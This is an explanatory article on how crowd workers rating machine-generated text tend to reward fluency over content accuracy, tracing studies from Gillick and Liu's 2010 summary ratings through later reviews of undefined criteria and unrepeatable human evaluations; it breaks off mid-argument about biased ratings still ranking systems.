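# How crowd raters judge generated text by its surface instead of its content

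## How people are asked to judge generated text

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a computer program has written and rate how good it is. Researchers rely on these ratings to compare language models, and developers also train models on them, so a bias the raters share can end up in those models. The raters are very often crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, usually with no training for the specific task. Since 2010, researchers have gathered evidence that these raters rely on how a text reads and overlook many of the problems with its content.

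The news item below illustrates the difference. It combines, with some rewording, two faults that *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) lists among its examples of errors in machine-written text. GPT-3 was OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

> Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said on Monday that the country's largest shopping mall will lay off or furlough hundreds of staff. The mall has no plans to restrict the number of hours its employees can work, he added.

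Someone skimming for bad English would accept this passage, because the grammar is fine and it reads like a wire story. But Trudeau was prime minister of Canada, never of Japan, and a furlough is a restriction on hours. A reader who follows politics would catch the first error at once, while others would have to look it up. Noticing that the second sentence contradicts the first takes no outside source, but the reader has to remember the first sentence and think about what a furlough is. Nobody can tell by reading whether any mall is laying anyone off. Dou and colleagues have a separate label, "Needs Google", for statements of this sort.

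Surface form is everything a reader can judge without checking what the text says, including grammar, spelling, style, tone and fluency. A content error is a fault in what the text says, such as a factual error, a contradiction, a breach of common sense or a claim that the text's own source does not support. Looking things up does not catch all content errors. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) found contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences they generated with ChatGPT (the 2023 version), and online text could not settle 35.2% of those contradictions.

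### The usual tasks

Raters most often use a rating scale. They read one text and give it a number, commonly from 1 to 5, for the text as a whole or for a broad quality such as coherence. This kind of score is called a holistic rating. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) gives "Is the language in the output fluent?" as a typical question about fluency. A rater can answer it without believing or checking any of the text's statements.

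Raters interpret the points on a scale differently. Someone who has seen only good texts may give a 3 to a text that someone who has seen bad ones would give a 5. The way a rater decides what the points mean is called calibration. Averaging the scores also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, an assumption that researchers leave unstated, according to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022).

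In side-by-side rating, the rater sees two texts for the same prompt and picks the better one instead of giving each a numerical score. In 2022 this was much less common than scoring, largely because of the cost of comparing many systems. Three systems require three pairings, and ten require 45. A preference is also only relative, so one text can win even when both are full of errors.

Other studies ask raters to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed each worker five passages and offered four answers, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The format descends from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Researchers have used it as a rough measure of quality, reasoning that a model must write well if readers mistake its text for a person's.

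Finally, raters can mark individual errors in the text, a method called span annotation. In the scheme of Dou and colleagues, the worker highlights the smallest stretch of words that contains a problem, chooses one of ten error types, grades the severity from 1 to 3 and writes a sentence of explanation. Workers earned $40 for a long qualifying exercise and needed 90 points out of 100 to continue. The instructions told them not to look up the statements they labelled "Needs Google", so the annotations record what a careful reader notices without checking facts.

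All of these tasks are forms of intrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by itself. Extrinsic evaluation measures how well a text helps its user do a job. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. An intrinsic evaluation would check whether the reports are readable and correct, while an extrinsic one would check whether they lead to sound decisions on the platform. A report in perfect English with the wrong wind speed might score well for readability and still send a crew out into a gale. Extrinsic tests are harder to design and standardise, and researchers run few of them. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) cite a 2015 count in which about 75% of text-generation systems had intrinsic evaluations, and their own informal look at newer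 papers suggested 90% or more.

### How crowd platforms work

For most of the period the main marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. Kauffman (2026), who worked there full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one time. Its chief rival among researchers is Prolific. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Of these, 53 had used Prolific, 47 had used Mechanical Turk, and 58 had done such studies to evaluate the output of models.

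On Mechanical Turk, a "requester" posted a batch of small tasks at a fixed price each. Workers completed and submitted tasks, and the requester approved or rejected each result. If the requester did nothing, the work was approved automatically after a standard limit of 30 days, according to Amazon's closing notice (2026). A worker whose task was rejected lost the fee and, as CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* explains, also got a lower approval rating, which determined which later tasks they could take. Requesters could set a minimum rating, and the example in Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* is 95%. Workers with fewer than 100 submissions counted as having 100%, so every newcomer passed, which may be why requesters often required a minimum number of completed tasks too. Clark and colleagues required an approval rate above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks.

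These filters select people whose past work nobody objected to. That work may still have been wrong, because requesters seldom have the right answers to check it against.

Payment by the task rewards speed. Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for five passages of at least 100 words each, with a written comment on every one, and set the price by an estimated $10 an hour. That allows seven and a half minutes. A worker who finishes in four earns at a rate of $18.75 an hour. One who keeps to the planned pace but spends two extra minutes checking a single claim online drops below $8. The trained workers of Dou and colleagues were quick as well: the price of $3.50 a paragraph, at a target of $15 an hour, assumed 14 minutes, and the median time was about three and a half. (The estimate may simply have been generous.)

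Low pay gave many workers a reason to hurry. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between 2014 and 2017. They put the median wage at about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum of $7.25. Part of the cause was unpaid time spent searching for tasks and working on tasks that workers abandoned or requesters rejected. Pay on Prolific is better. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* states a minimum of $8 an hour, and workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) received $12. But the fee for a study is fixed in advance, so workers still earn more per hour if they finish early.

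Platforms and researchers guard against carelessness mostly with attention checks. One kind is an instruction to click a particular answer. Another is an absurd statement that no attentive person could agree with, such as a claim to swim the Atlantic to work every day. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* forbids checks that assume prior knowledge, such as a statement that the 1980 Olympics were in Berlin (they were in Moscow). The rule is fair to workers, who should not lose money over a gap in their general knowledge, but it also means that the permitted checks don't test the knowledge a rater needs to catch a false fact.

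Under Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, researchers may refuse to pay workers for failed attention checks, clear lack of effort or exceptional speed, but not for low accuracy. A worker who reads every passage but misses every content error is therefore paid in full. Exceptional speed means three standard deviations below the mean time, which does little to exclude workers when times vary widely. Dou and colleagues ran their error-marking task on Mechanical Turk, so Prolific's rule did not apply, but the mean time was 265 seconds and the standard deviation 199, which would put the cut-off at minus 332 seconds.

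Some workers now use a chatbot to do the task. In a survey of 100 researchers by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a model. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers do this, while Prolific puts the share among its own participants below 1%, based on internal audits. The two estimates probably don't measure the same thing. It is also easier to check for chatbot use in written answers than in ratings on a scale.

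Training is the obvious remedy for poor judgments, but papers seldom mention it. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers of 2018 to 2025 and found a statement about training for 18.7% of them. They do not treat a missing statement as proof that there was no training. They also found that studies that evaluate models leave out more such details than studies that build datasets.

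### Agreement, precision and recall

Because there is no answer key, researchers usually check whether the raters agree with each other. The percentage of matching answers is misleading, because two raters who both choose the same option nearly every time will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

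Suppose two raters read ten texts and say of each whether it contains a content error.

| How the raters behave | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Plain agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They rarely report errors | 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |
| They report errors half the time | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| They go by how smoothly a text reads | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

The raters who rarely report errors gave 20 answers, 18 "no" and 2 "yes". Two answers drawn at random from these would differ with probability (2 × 18 × 2) / (20 × 19), or 0.19. The raters differed on 20% of the texts, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.19, slightly below zero, which means their 80% agreement is no better than chance. Raters who say "yes" half the time would differ by chance on 53% of the texts, so for them 80% agreement is well above chance.

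Suppose that, in the bottom row, five of the texts are fluent but each gives a false date, while the other five are clumsy but entirely accurate. Both raters report errors in the clumsy texts and pass the fluent ones. Alpha is 1, which means perfect agreement, but both raters are wrong about all ten texts. Agreement shows that raters respond to the same thing, which could be fluency or accuracy.

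Real data also show a gap between agreement and accuracy, though a less stark one. Clark and colleagues tried several short trainings for the guessing task. The group that agreed most, with an alpha of 0.11, guessed correctly 50% of the time, while another group reading the same stories had an alpha of 0.06 and reached 57%. Researchers still sometimes rely on agreement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, in which workers labelled interview excerpts about vaccination, tested new workers on excerpts that earlier annotators had strongly agreed on. That seems reasonable for a label like "family and friends", but if workers had to judge whether a date is right, the test would build in whatever the earlier annotators had overlooked.

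Alpha can overstate how much annotators agree. For false facts that a reader recognises, Dou and colleagues report an alpha of 0.98, yet only 12% of the words that at least one annotator marked with that label were also marked by another. They attribute this to the rarity of such errors, since nearly all the agreement is that nothing is wrong. Their method may also have raised alpha, because they computed it for each paragraph and averaged the results, and a paragraph that nobody marked looks like perfect agreement.

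Precision and recall are better measures when someone has established the real errors by checking. Suppose a text contains ten errors, and a rater marks five places, four of which are real errors. Precision is the share of marks that are real errors, here four out of five, or 80%. Recall is the share of real errors that the rater marked, here four out of ten, or 40%. Dou and colleagues advise treating each annotator of rare errors as having high precision and low recall, which means trusting the marks but inferring little from their absence. They therefore collected ten annotations per paragraph. If each of ten people independently caught 30% of the errors, together they would catch about 97%. But independence is a strong assumption, and adding raters doesn't help find an error that everyone misses because the sentence reads well.

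### Three separate claims

Crowd raters may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, they may give reasons based on the text's surface for their judgments, and they may miss content errors. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, but discussions of crowd raters tend to treat them as one.

Clark and colleagues asked crowd workers whether texts were written by a person or by GPT-3, and the workers were right 49.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This result reflects how closely GPT-3's text resembles human writing. A reader could spot every mistake in a story and still answer "human", since people make mistakes too. A reader could also recognise a machine by a stock phrase without taking in what the text says.

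Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the workers' comments and found that 47% of the labels they assigned concerned form (format, style and tone) and 25% concerned content. Workers who had not answered "definitely human-written" had to say what change would make the text seem more human-like, and this question encouraged comments about style. The reasons people gave may also differ from what influenced their judgments. When other workers first practised on three examples with explanations, the share of labels concerning content doubled to 50%, but accuracy rose only slightly, to 55%.

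Neither result shows how many content errors the workers missed, because nobody had listed the errors in those passages. Gehrmann and colleagues judged the field's usual evaluations "ill-suited to detect issues with the content" of what models write. They may well be right, but testing the claim requires texts with known errors and a count of how many the raters report or penalize. Summaries suit this test better than stories do, because a summary can be checked against its source document.

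## 2008–2010: crowd workers and experts disagree about summaries

The first tests of Mechanical Turk in language research were encouraging. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared workers' answers on five small labelling tasks with those of the expert annotators of existing research datasets. The workers rated the emotion in headlines, rated how similar two words are, judged whether one sentence follows from another, identified which of two events came first, and chose the right meaning of "president" in a paragraph. With ten answers per item, all 21,690 labels cost $25.82. In the emotion task, a single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43, compared with 0.58 between one expert and the others, but the average of four workers did as well as one expert. In the "president" task, the majority of workers differed from the experts on one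 of 177 examples, and the experts were wrong on that example.

These items were short, and each question asked about one thing. The result was different for harder labels. *Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2011), by Fort, Adda and Cohen, cites a 2010 study of word meanings in which a few trained annotators beat a larger number of untrained workers. The words in that study had 9.5 meanings on average, compared with three for "president".

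Callison-Burch (2009), in *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, moved closer to judging quality. Experts, in this case computational linguists who build translation systems, had ranked German-to-English translations of news sentences by 11 systems, five at a time. Callison-Burch put the same 200 screens on Mechanical Turk, with five workers for each, and paid $9.75 in all. Guessing would match an expert's verdict on a pair of translations a third of the time. One worker matched it 41% of the time and five workers together 53%, while experts matched each other 58% of the time. Giving more weight to the better workers closed the remaining gap. (The busiest worker, with 190 of the roughly 1,000 completed screens, did about as well as chance and was probably clicking at random.)

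The screen also showed a professional translation of each sentence, so workers who knew no German could check the meaning one sentence at a time.

### Eight summarizers for $55

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, tried the same approach on summaries from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each program received ten news articles and a topic, such as "Describe Peter Jennings' lung cancer and its effects", and had to write a 100-word summary. Eight NIST assessors served as the experts and scored summaries from 1 to 10 for linguistic quality and for overall quality. NIST's *TAC 2009 AESOP Task Guidelines* (2009) define the overall score as a combination of content and linguistic quality.

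Such scoring is slow. Gillick and Liu allow 25 minutes to read or skim the ten articles and five more for each summary, so one person would need almost 48 hours to score eight systems on 44 topics. The crowd version cost $55, with two workers per summary at 7 cents each, because it left out the articles. The form they used did not mention that there were any. Each worker read the topic, two reference summaries written by experts and then the program's summary, and scored the last from 1 to 10 for overall quality, linguistic quality and information content.

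Workers needed an approval rate of at least 96%. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the completed tasks because the worker had spent less than 25 seconds on them, usually giving tens throughout. Raising the pay to 10 cents brought in more of this rushed work. The instructions also warned workers that they would not be paid if their scores strayed from other workers' average. This rewards workers for guessing other people's scores, and a hurried reader's easiest guess is probably based on how well the text reads.

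One of the eight systems, system F, was a simple baseline that copied the opening sentences of the newest article until it reached 100 words. These sentences read well because a journalist had written them to follow one another, but the opening of one article seldom gives a good answer to a question about ten articles. The other systems tended to take sentences out of context, which can make references unclear. In *The ICSI/UTD Summarization System at TAC 2009*, Gillick, Favre and colleagues (2009) found that about half of the previous year's summaries with low language scores had an unclear reference, often a pronoun for someone the summary had not named.

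The average scores from Gillick and Liu were:

| System | Experts: overall | Crowd: overall | Experts: language | Crowd: language | Crowd: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 5.64 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 5.27 | 6.97 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 4.93 | 6.85 | 6.49 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 6.50 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 4.70 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| F (copied opening) | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 7.78 | 6.56 |
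| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 3.43 | 6.33 | 6.28 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 6.06 | 5.62 |

Both groups gave F their highest score for language. The experts still ranked it sixth of eight overall, while the crowd ranked it first.

### How closely overall quality followed language

A correlation coefficient puts a number on this. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is near 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together. With x for a system's overall score, y for its language score, and bars for the averages over the eight systems:

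r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

In the experts' scores, F is 0.49 below average overall and 1.70 above average on language, so it contributes −0.83 to the sum on top. The whole sum is 0.66 and the denominator is 4.65, which gives r = 0.14. In the crowd's scores F is above average on both, by 0.65 and 0.98, and contributes +0.64. The sum is 1.87, the denominator is 1.97, and r = 0.95. (Gillick and Liu do not report these coefficients, which are a calculation from their table.)

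Experts do care about language, despite the 0.14. Without F, that figure rises to 0.50, and the crowd's rises to 0.98. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) gives a better idea of how experts behave, because it compares their average scores for 58 systems. The overall score correlated at 0.76 with readability and at 0.95 with the Pyramid score, a separate measure of content. The Pyramid score credits a summary for each fact it shares with four human-written ones, and gives more credit for facts that more of the humans included. The same kind of baseline took part that year and came first of the 58 on readability, 50th on content and about 40th overall. So experts reward good writing, but they mostly mark down a well-written summary that has little of the right content.

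The workers scored system F 1.22 points lower on content than on language, while the gap was at most 0.44 for every other system. This suggests that they noticed F's content was weaker than its language, although Gillick and Liu suspect that workers had trouble telling the two apart. The workers then seem to have based F's overall score on its language. This reading is tentative, since significance tests separated only six of the 28 possible pairs of systems on content, against 13 pairs for the experts' overall scores.

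### Noise and shared bias

Two workers who scored the same summary differed by an average of 2.4 points on overall quality. Gillick and Liu also found that the judge's identity, by itself, explained 44% of the variance in the crowd's overall scores and 28% in the experts'. The system that wrote the summary explained only 5% for the crowd and 13% for the experts. Crowd scores therefore depended much more on the worker than on the system, which makes them a poor basis for ranking systems.

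The figure of 0.44 is inflated, though, by the number of workers. They did about five tasks each, so there were over a hundred of them, and a model with that many judges explains some of the variance by chance. If each of the 352 summaries had a random score, a model with 100 judges would explain about 28% of the variance on average, and one with eight judges about 2%. The comparison of 0.05 with 0.13 is fairer, because both groups scored the same eight systems.

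Hiring more workers reduces this kind of noise. A score can be treated as the sum of three parts: the quality the summary deserves, an error that all raters share, and an error specific to each rater. Averaging over n independent raters divides the typical size of the third part by √n but leaves the second unchanged. The differences between Gillick and Liu's workers imply individual errors of roughly 2.2 points. If a summary deserves a 4 and every worker adds two points for smooth prose, the average of two workers will be about 6, give or take 1.6, and the average of a hundred will be 6, give or take 0.2. The larger group gives a more precise average, but it is still two points too high. Gillick and Liu therefore doubted that more workers per summary would bring the crowd's ranking into line with the experts'.

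Some ways of combining votes could make a shared bias worse. Snow and colleagues adjusted each worker's vote by comparing a sample of that worker's answers with expert labels, which raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Callison-Burch tried weighting workers by their agreement with experts and, separately, by their agreement with other workers, and found that the two methods worked equally well. The second is cheaper because it needs no expert labels. It worked for translations presumably because the judgments the workers shared were mostly sound. If they had all favoured smooth prose, the second method would have given the most weight to the workers who favoured it most.

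### Weak points of the comparison

The experts knew far more about each topic than the workers did. *Overview of DUC 2006* (Dang, 2006) describes an earlier NIST evaluation in which every assessor had written a summary of the topic before judging others. In 2009 each expert also scored all the systems on a topic, and so saw good and bad answers to the same question, while a typical worker saw about five summaries. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference in information and calibration rather than from skill. Gillick and Liu could have separated these causes by showing some workers the articles or giving some experts the crowd's form, but they did neither. The missing articles only partly excuse the workers' ratings of F, because the workers had two reference summaries and could see what F left out.

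F's main fault was also omission. It copied its sentences from a real news story, so there is no reason to think it stated many falsehoods. The experiment shows that raters gave too little weight to missing information. It does not show whether they also overlook false statements, which later summarization studies examined.

The experts were not perfectly consistent either. The summaries submitted in 2009 included 226 identical pairs, and the expert gave both copies the same overall score in only 53% of them, though the scores never differed by more than two points on a ten-point scale. The crowd's 2.4 points is a difference between two people, so it is not directly comparable. Inconsistency of this size hardly affects a ranking over many topics. In *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation* (2012), Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues removed the topics of the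 two least consistent assessors from the 2011 evaluation, and the new ranking on overall quality correlated with the old one at 0.989.

Good prose can sway experts too. In one of Dang's examples, a summary about global warming got 3 out of 5 for content but 5 out of 5 overall. Dang also estimated how much each of the ten assessors' overall scores depended on content and on five aspects of language. Content had the largest weight for nine of them. The tenth assessor's weights were 0.53 for coherence and 0.20 for content, which looks similar to how the crowd workers judged summaries.

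The biggest limitation is that nearly all of the disagreement comes from one of the eight systems, F. Without it, the crowd's overall averages correlate with the experts' at 0.98 (calculated from the table), and only D and E swap places in the ranking. F also came first only narrowly, with 7.06 against 7.03 for A, and its score was not significantly different from those of A, B or C. A and B were apparently Gillick and Liu's own entries, judging by their scores, so the crowd rated a copying program about as highly as their work. The significant differences were that the experts rated F below A, B and C, while the crowd rated it above D, E, G and H.

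The crowd's agreement with the experts on the other seven systems is weak evidence that workers were judging content. For those seven, the crowd's language scores alone correlate with the experts' overall scores at 0.99, so a worker who judged only the English would have ranked them just as well. Only F combined the best language with weak content, so only its scores could show whether workers were following language or content.

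Gillick and Liu advise researchers who use untrained judges to include some summaries that experts have already scored, so that any difference between the two groups' scores shows up. Those summaries would need to include cases like F. Gillick and Liu also suggest replacing the overall score with a task that isolates content, or with an extrinsic test such as the comprehension exercise that Callison-Burch had run on translations. In that exercise, workers read either a human or a machine translation of news articles and then answered questions about them. They got 94% right with the human translation, 85% with the best system's and 50% with the worst system's.

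Meanwhile, cheap crowd work was spreading fast. In November 2010, Fort and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics and found 86 papers that had used Mechanical Turk. They worried that funders would come to treat crowd prices as the normal cost of an evaluation, leaving little money for slower methods.

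## 2018–2024: reviews find undefined criteria and studies that cannot be repeated

By the late 2010s, human ratings were standard in text generation research, and several groups began surveying published papers to see how the ratings had been collected. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Fluency was the most common criterion, used in 13 papers, followed by naturalness in 8. Twenty-five criteria appeared only once. Of the papers with human ratings, 55% gave the number of raters and 18% described the raters. Only three of the 89 papers included an extrinsic evaluation.

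The same group's later review, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), found similar habits in a larger sample. According to figures Gehrmann and colleagues cite from it, 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales (ordered points, such as 1 to 5). The median evaluation used 100 texts, and 23% of papers tested their results for statistical significance.

### Fifteen meanings of "fluency"

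The names of the criteria turned out to be unreliable too. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, collected all 165 papers with human evaluations from the main text-generation conferences of 2000 to 2019. These contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality, under 204 different names. Using the definitions, the wording of the questions and whatever other clues they could find, Howcroft and colleagues reduced the 204 names to 71 distinct criteria. Many names covered several of these:

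| Name in the papers | Number of meanings | Some of the things it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | grammar; readability; likeness to human writing; form and content together |
| Readability | 10 | fluency; usefulness for the reader's task; overall quality |
| Coherence | 8 | good ordering; correct content; fluency and grammar |
| Naturalness | 6 | clarity; likeness to human writing |
| Quality | 5 | form and content together; fluency, grammar and faithfulness to the input |

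A coherence score could therefore reflect content in one paper and grammar in another. Howcroft and colleagues also found 50 questions that combined several criteria, and give "how grammatical and readable is this text?" as an example. A rater who finds a text grammatical but hard to follow has to decide which matters more.

The papers did not define the criterion for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and for 311 they did not give the question raters answered. Raters may still have seen definitions that the papers left out. But in a 2021 study of language tasks on Mechanical Turk, which Gehrmann and colleagues cite, researchers examined the tasks themselves and judged the instructions flawed, vague or insufficient in 28% of them.

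The figure of 15 meanings is approximate. When nine of the researchers independently coded the same ten papers, their agreement on the criterion (alpha) was 0.12, and it rose only to 0.19 when they worked in pairs. Agreement was low partly because one coder might assign a single criterion where another assigned two. Still, these specialists spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper and often could not agree on what its raters had judged.

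### How raters fill in an undefined criterion

A crowd worker asked to score "coherence" from 1 to 5, without a definition, must decide what the word means. Awkward sentences are obvious on a first reading, but finding a contradiction between distant paragraphs may take a second. When the fee per task is fixed, workers earn more per hour by scoring coherence on how well the sentences read, and the question allows this.

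If raters work this way, their scores for supposedly separate qualities should rise and fall together. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*. Three programs turned lists of facts about restaurants and hotels, such as area and price range, into 2,460 short descriptions. Three workers scored each description from 1 to 6 on whether it gave all the useful information, whether a native speaker could have produced it (naturalness), and its overall quality. All three scores were highly correlated, with a correlation of 0.81 between naturalness and quality.

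The correlation of 0.81 is less surprising given that the question defined quality as "grammatical correctness and fluency". Someone who saw only the results table would probably assume that a high quality score meant the facts were right too. Scores can also correlate without any error by the raters, because a program that writes good sentences may also be better at including the facts.

A follow-up experiment helps to separate these explanations. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, took 100 descriptions from each of three programs and had three workers rate each one under two designs. In the first, workers saw the facts and answered all three questions in one task. In the second, each question was a separate task, and workers who judged naturalness did not see the facts. The question about quality now covered grammar, fluency, adequacy and "other important factors". On a six-point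 scale the correlations were:

| Scores | Questions asked together | Questions asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and naturalness | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Quality and informativeness | 0.00 | 0.54 |

A likely explanation for the change is that workers who had a separate question about information took "quality" to mean only the language. When workers saw the facts and had only quality to judge, they seem to have checked whether the description matched. Differences between the programs can't explain the change, because the descriptions were the same in both designs. Generous raters can't explain it on their own either. A worker who gives everything high marks would raise quality and informativeness together, but those two scores were uncorrelated when the same worker gave both.

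In the combined task, crowd workers agreed far more about informativeness than about naturalness. The intra-class correlation, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.93 for informativeness and 0.07 for naturalness. This complicates the idea that crowd workers always judge by surface form. But each text was very short and the facts to check were on the screen, while few crowd workers who rate a story or a long answer have a list of facts to check.

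The split was also less clear with other scoring methods. When workers scored descriptions as a ratio to a reference sentence (twice as good, half as good), quality in the combined task correlated at 0.44 with naturalness and 0.48 with informativeness.

Asking the questions separately is a workable remedy, though it means running and paying for more tasks. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition that did this for 21 systems. Readers of other papers can rarely tell which design the researchers used. In the review by van der Lee and colleagues, only 12.5% of papers gave details such as the order of the texts or whether raters judged the criteria together.

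### What researchers left out

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 in which Mechanical Turk workers had judged stories, puns, metaphors and similar texts. The most common rating scale had 5 points. Of the 24 papers that used it, 19 labelled only the two ends, so workers had to decide what a 3 meant. Fourteen papers did not report the number of raters, 32 left out the workers' qualifications and 35 left out their pay. All the texts were in English, but only 11 papers mentioned restricting the work to English-speaking countries or testing the workers' English.

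Gehrmann and colleagues scored 66 papers from 2021 on 29 recommended practices for datasets, automatic measures and human ratings. The average paper followed 27% of the practices, and the best followed 58%. None of the 48 papers with human evaluations had estimated in advance how many ratings it needed, and only one released the individual ratings. About half of the 66 made claims about the overall quality of their systems' output after evaluating something narrower, so a high score for fluency, for example, could be presented as evidence that a system writes better texts.

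The newest large review suggests that the gaps have persisted. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating longer texts for 20 details of their human evaluations. The median paper reported seven. Nearly all (98%) named what the raters judged, but only about half included the raters' guidelines, and 6% reported filtering out poor answers, for example with attention checks.

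| Review | Years of papers | Number of raters given | Question or instructions given | Pay given | Statistical testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Lee and colleagues | 2018 | 55% | – | – | 33% |
| Howcroft and colleagues | 2000–2019 | – | 35% | – | – |
| Karpinska and colleagues | 2018–2020 | 69% | – | 22% | – |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | 2021 | – | 82% | – | 25% |
| Mei and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 77% | about 50% | 29% | 9% |

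The rows don't form a trend because each review drew on different papers and gave credit by different rules. For the 82%, any description of the set-up was enough, while for the 35%, a paper had to include the actual question. Raters in the newest sample were also often not crowd workers. Among papers that described their raters, half used people the researchers called experts and 31% used students. Expertise may help these raters notice errors, but they still need the researcher to define "quality".

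Researchers have had a standard form for these details since *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), which takes some of its questions from the review by Howcroft and colleagues. But it is hard to get people to fill in such forms properly. Mei and colleagues note that authors complete checklists themselves and that peer reviewers rarely check the answers.

### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

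Missing details matter most to someone who wants to repeat an evaluation. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, pointed out that it was generally unclear which evaluations were comparable, and so which should give similar results for the same texts.

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson, Reiter and Mille, 2023) estimated that other researchers could repeat about 5% of recent human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with help from the original authors. An evaluation counted as repeatable only if enough detail was available and there was no prohibitive obstacle to running it again.

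The ReproHum project aimed to repeat evaluations on a larger scale by having partner laboratories each rerun published experiments. Its organisers described their search for suitable studies in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, also from 2023. Only 13% of the papers they considered had few enough obstacles to repetition and enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they selected had flaws serious enough to make an exact repeat questionable, so they decided instead to standardise each experiment and then have it run twice.

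*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in every experiment selected for a project to repeat earlier studies. In some cases a coding error had loaded the wrong system's texts, so the raters judged different texts from the ones the paper claimed. Other researchers had excluded participants or answers without a rule set in advance, or had published numbers that did not match their data. The project could select only studies with enough information to repeat, so there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes in the studies it left out.

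Some repeats went fairly well. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a test of a program that detects missing or added content in translations. The original covered Chinese and German, but the repeat covered only German because skilled raters were available for that language. It broadly confirmed the original conclusions, though some scores differed by a statistically significant amount. In *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), raters ranked three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks by how well they covered the important points, and the results supported the original findings. But the paper with the 2023 estimate also surveyed earlier repeats, which often differed from the originals in both scores and conclusions.

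Language-technology results in general are also hard to reproduce. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an analysis in which repeated experiments exactly matched the original score in 14% of cases and gave a worse one in 59%, which leaves about 27% with a better score. If the differences were pure chance, better and worse scores should be about equally common, so the published scores were probably too favourable on average. The people repeating the experiments may also have been less skilled at running someone else's system. These figures are not specific to human ratings, whose results can change with the raters as well as with the system.

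Fuller reporting would not remove all of this variation. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) suggests that past reporting standards are only part of the problem, because a text may have no objective quality to measure. That is plausible for how enjoyable a story is, but much less so for whether a restaurant description has the right price range, on which the workers in *RankME* agreed closely.

### When a flawed rating still ranks systems correctly

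A common reply to these criticisms is that researchers mostly want to know which system is better, and a biased rating can still tell them. This is often true. Suppose raters give each system an average score of

score = L + 0.3C + 0.7S

where L is their general leniency, C is the quality of the content and S is the quality of the surface form. The difference between two systems is then 0.3ΔC + 0.7ΔS, where Δ means the difference in each quality. Leniency cancels out. If one system is better on both content and surface form, it wins whatever the weights are.

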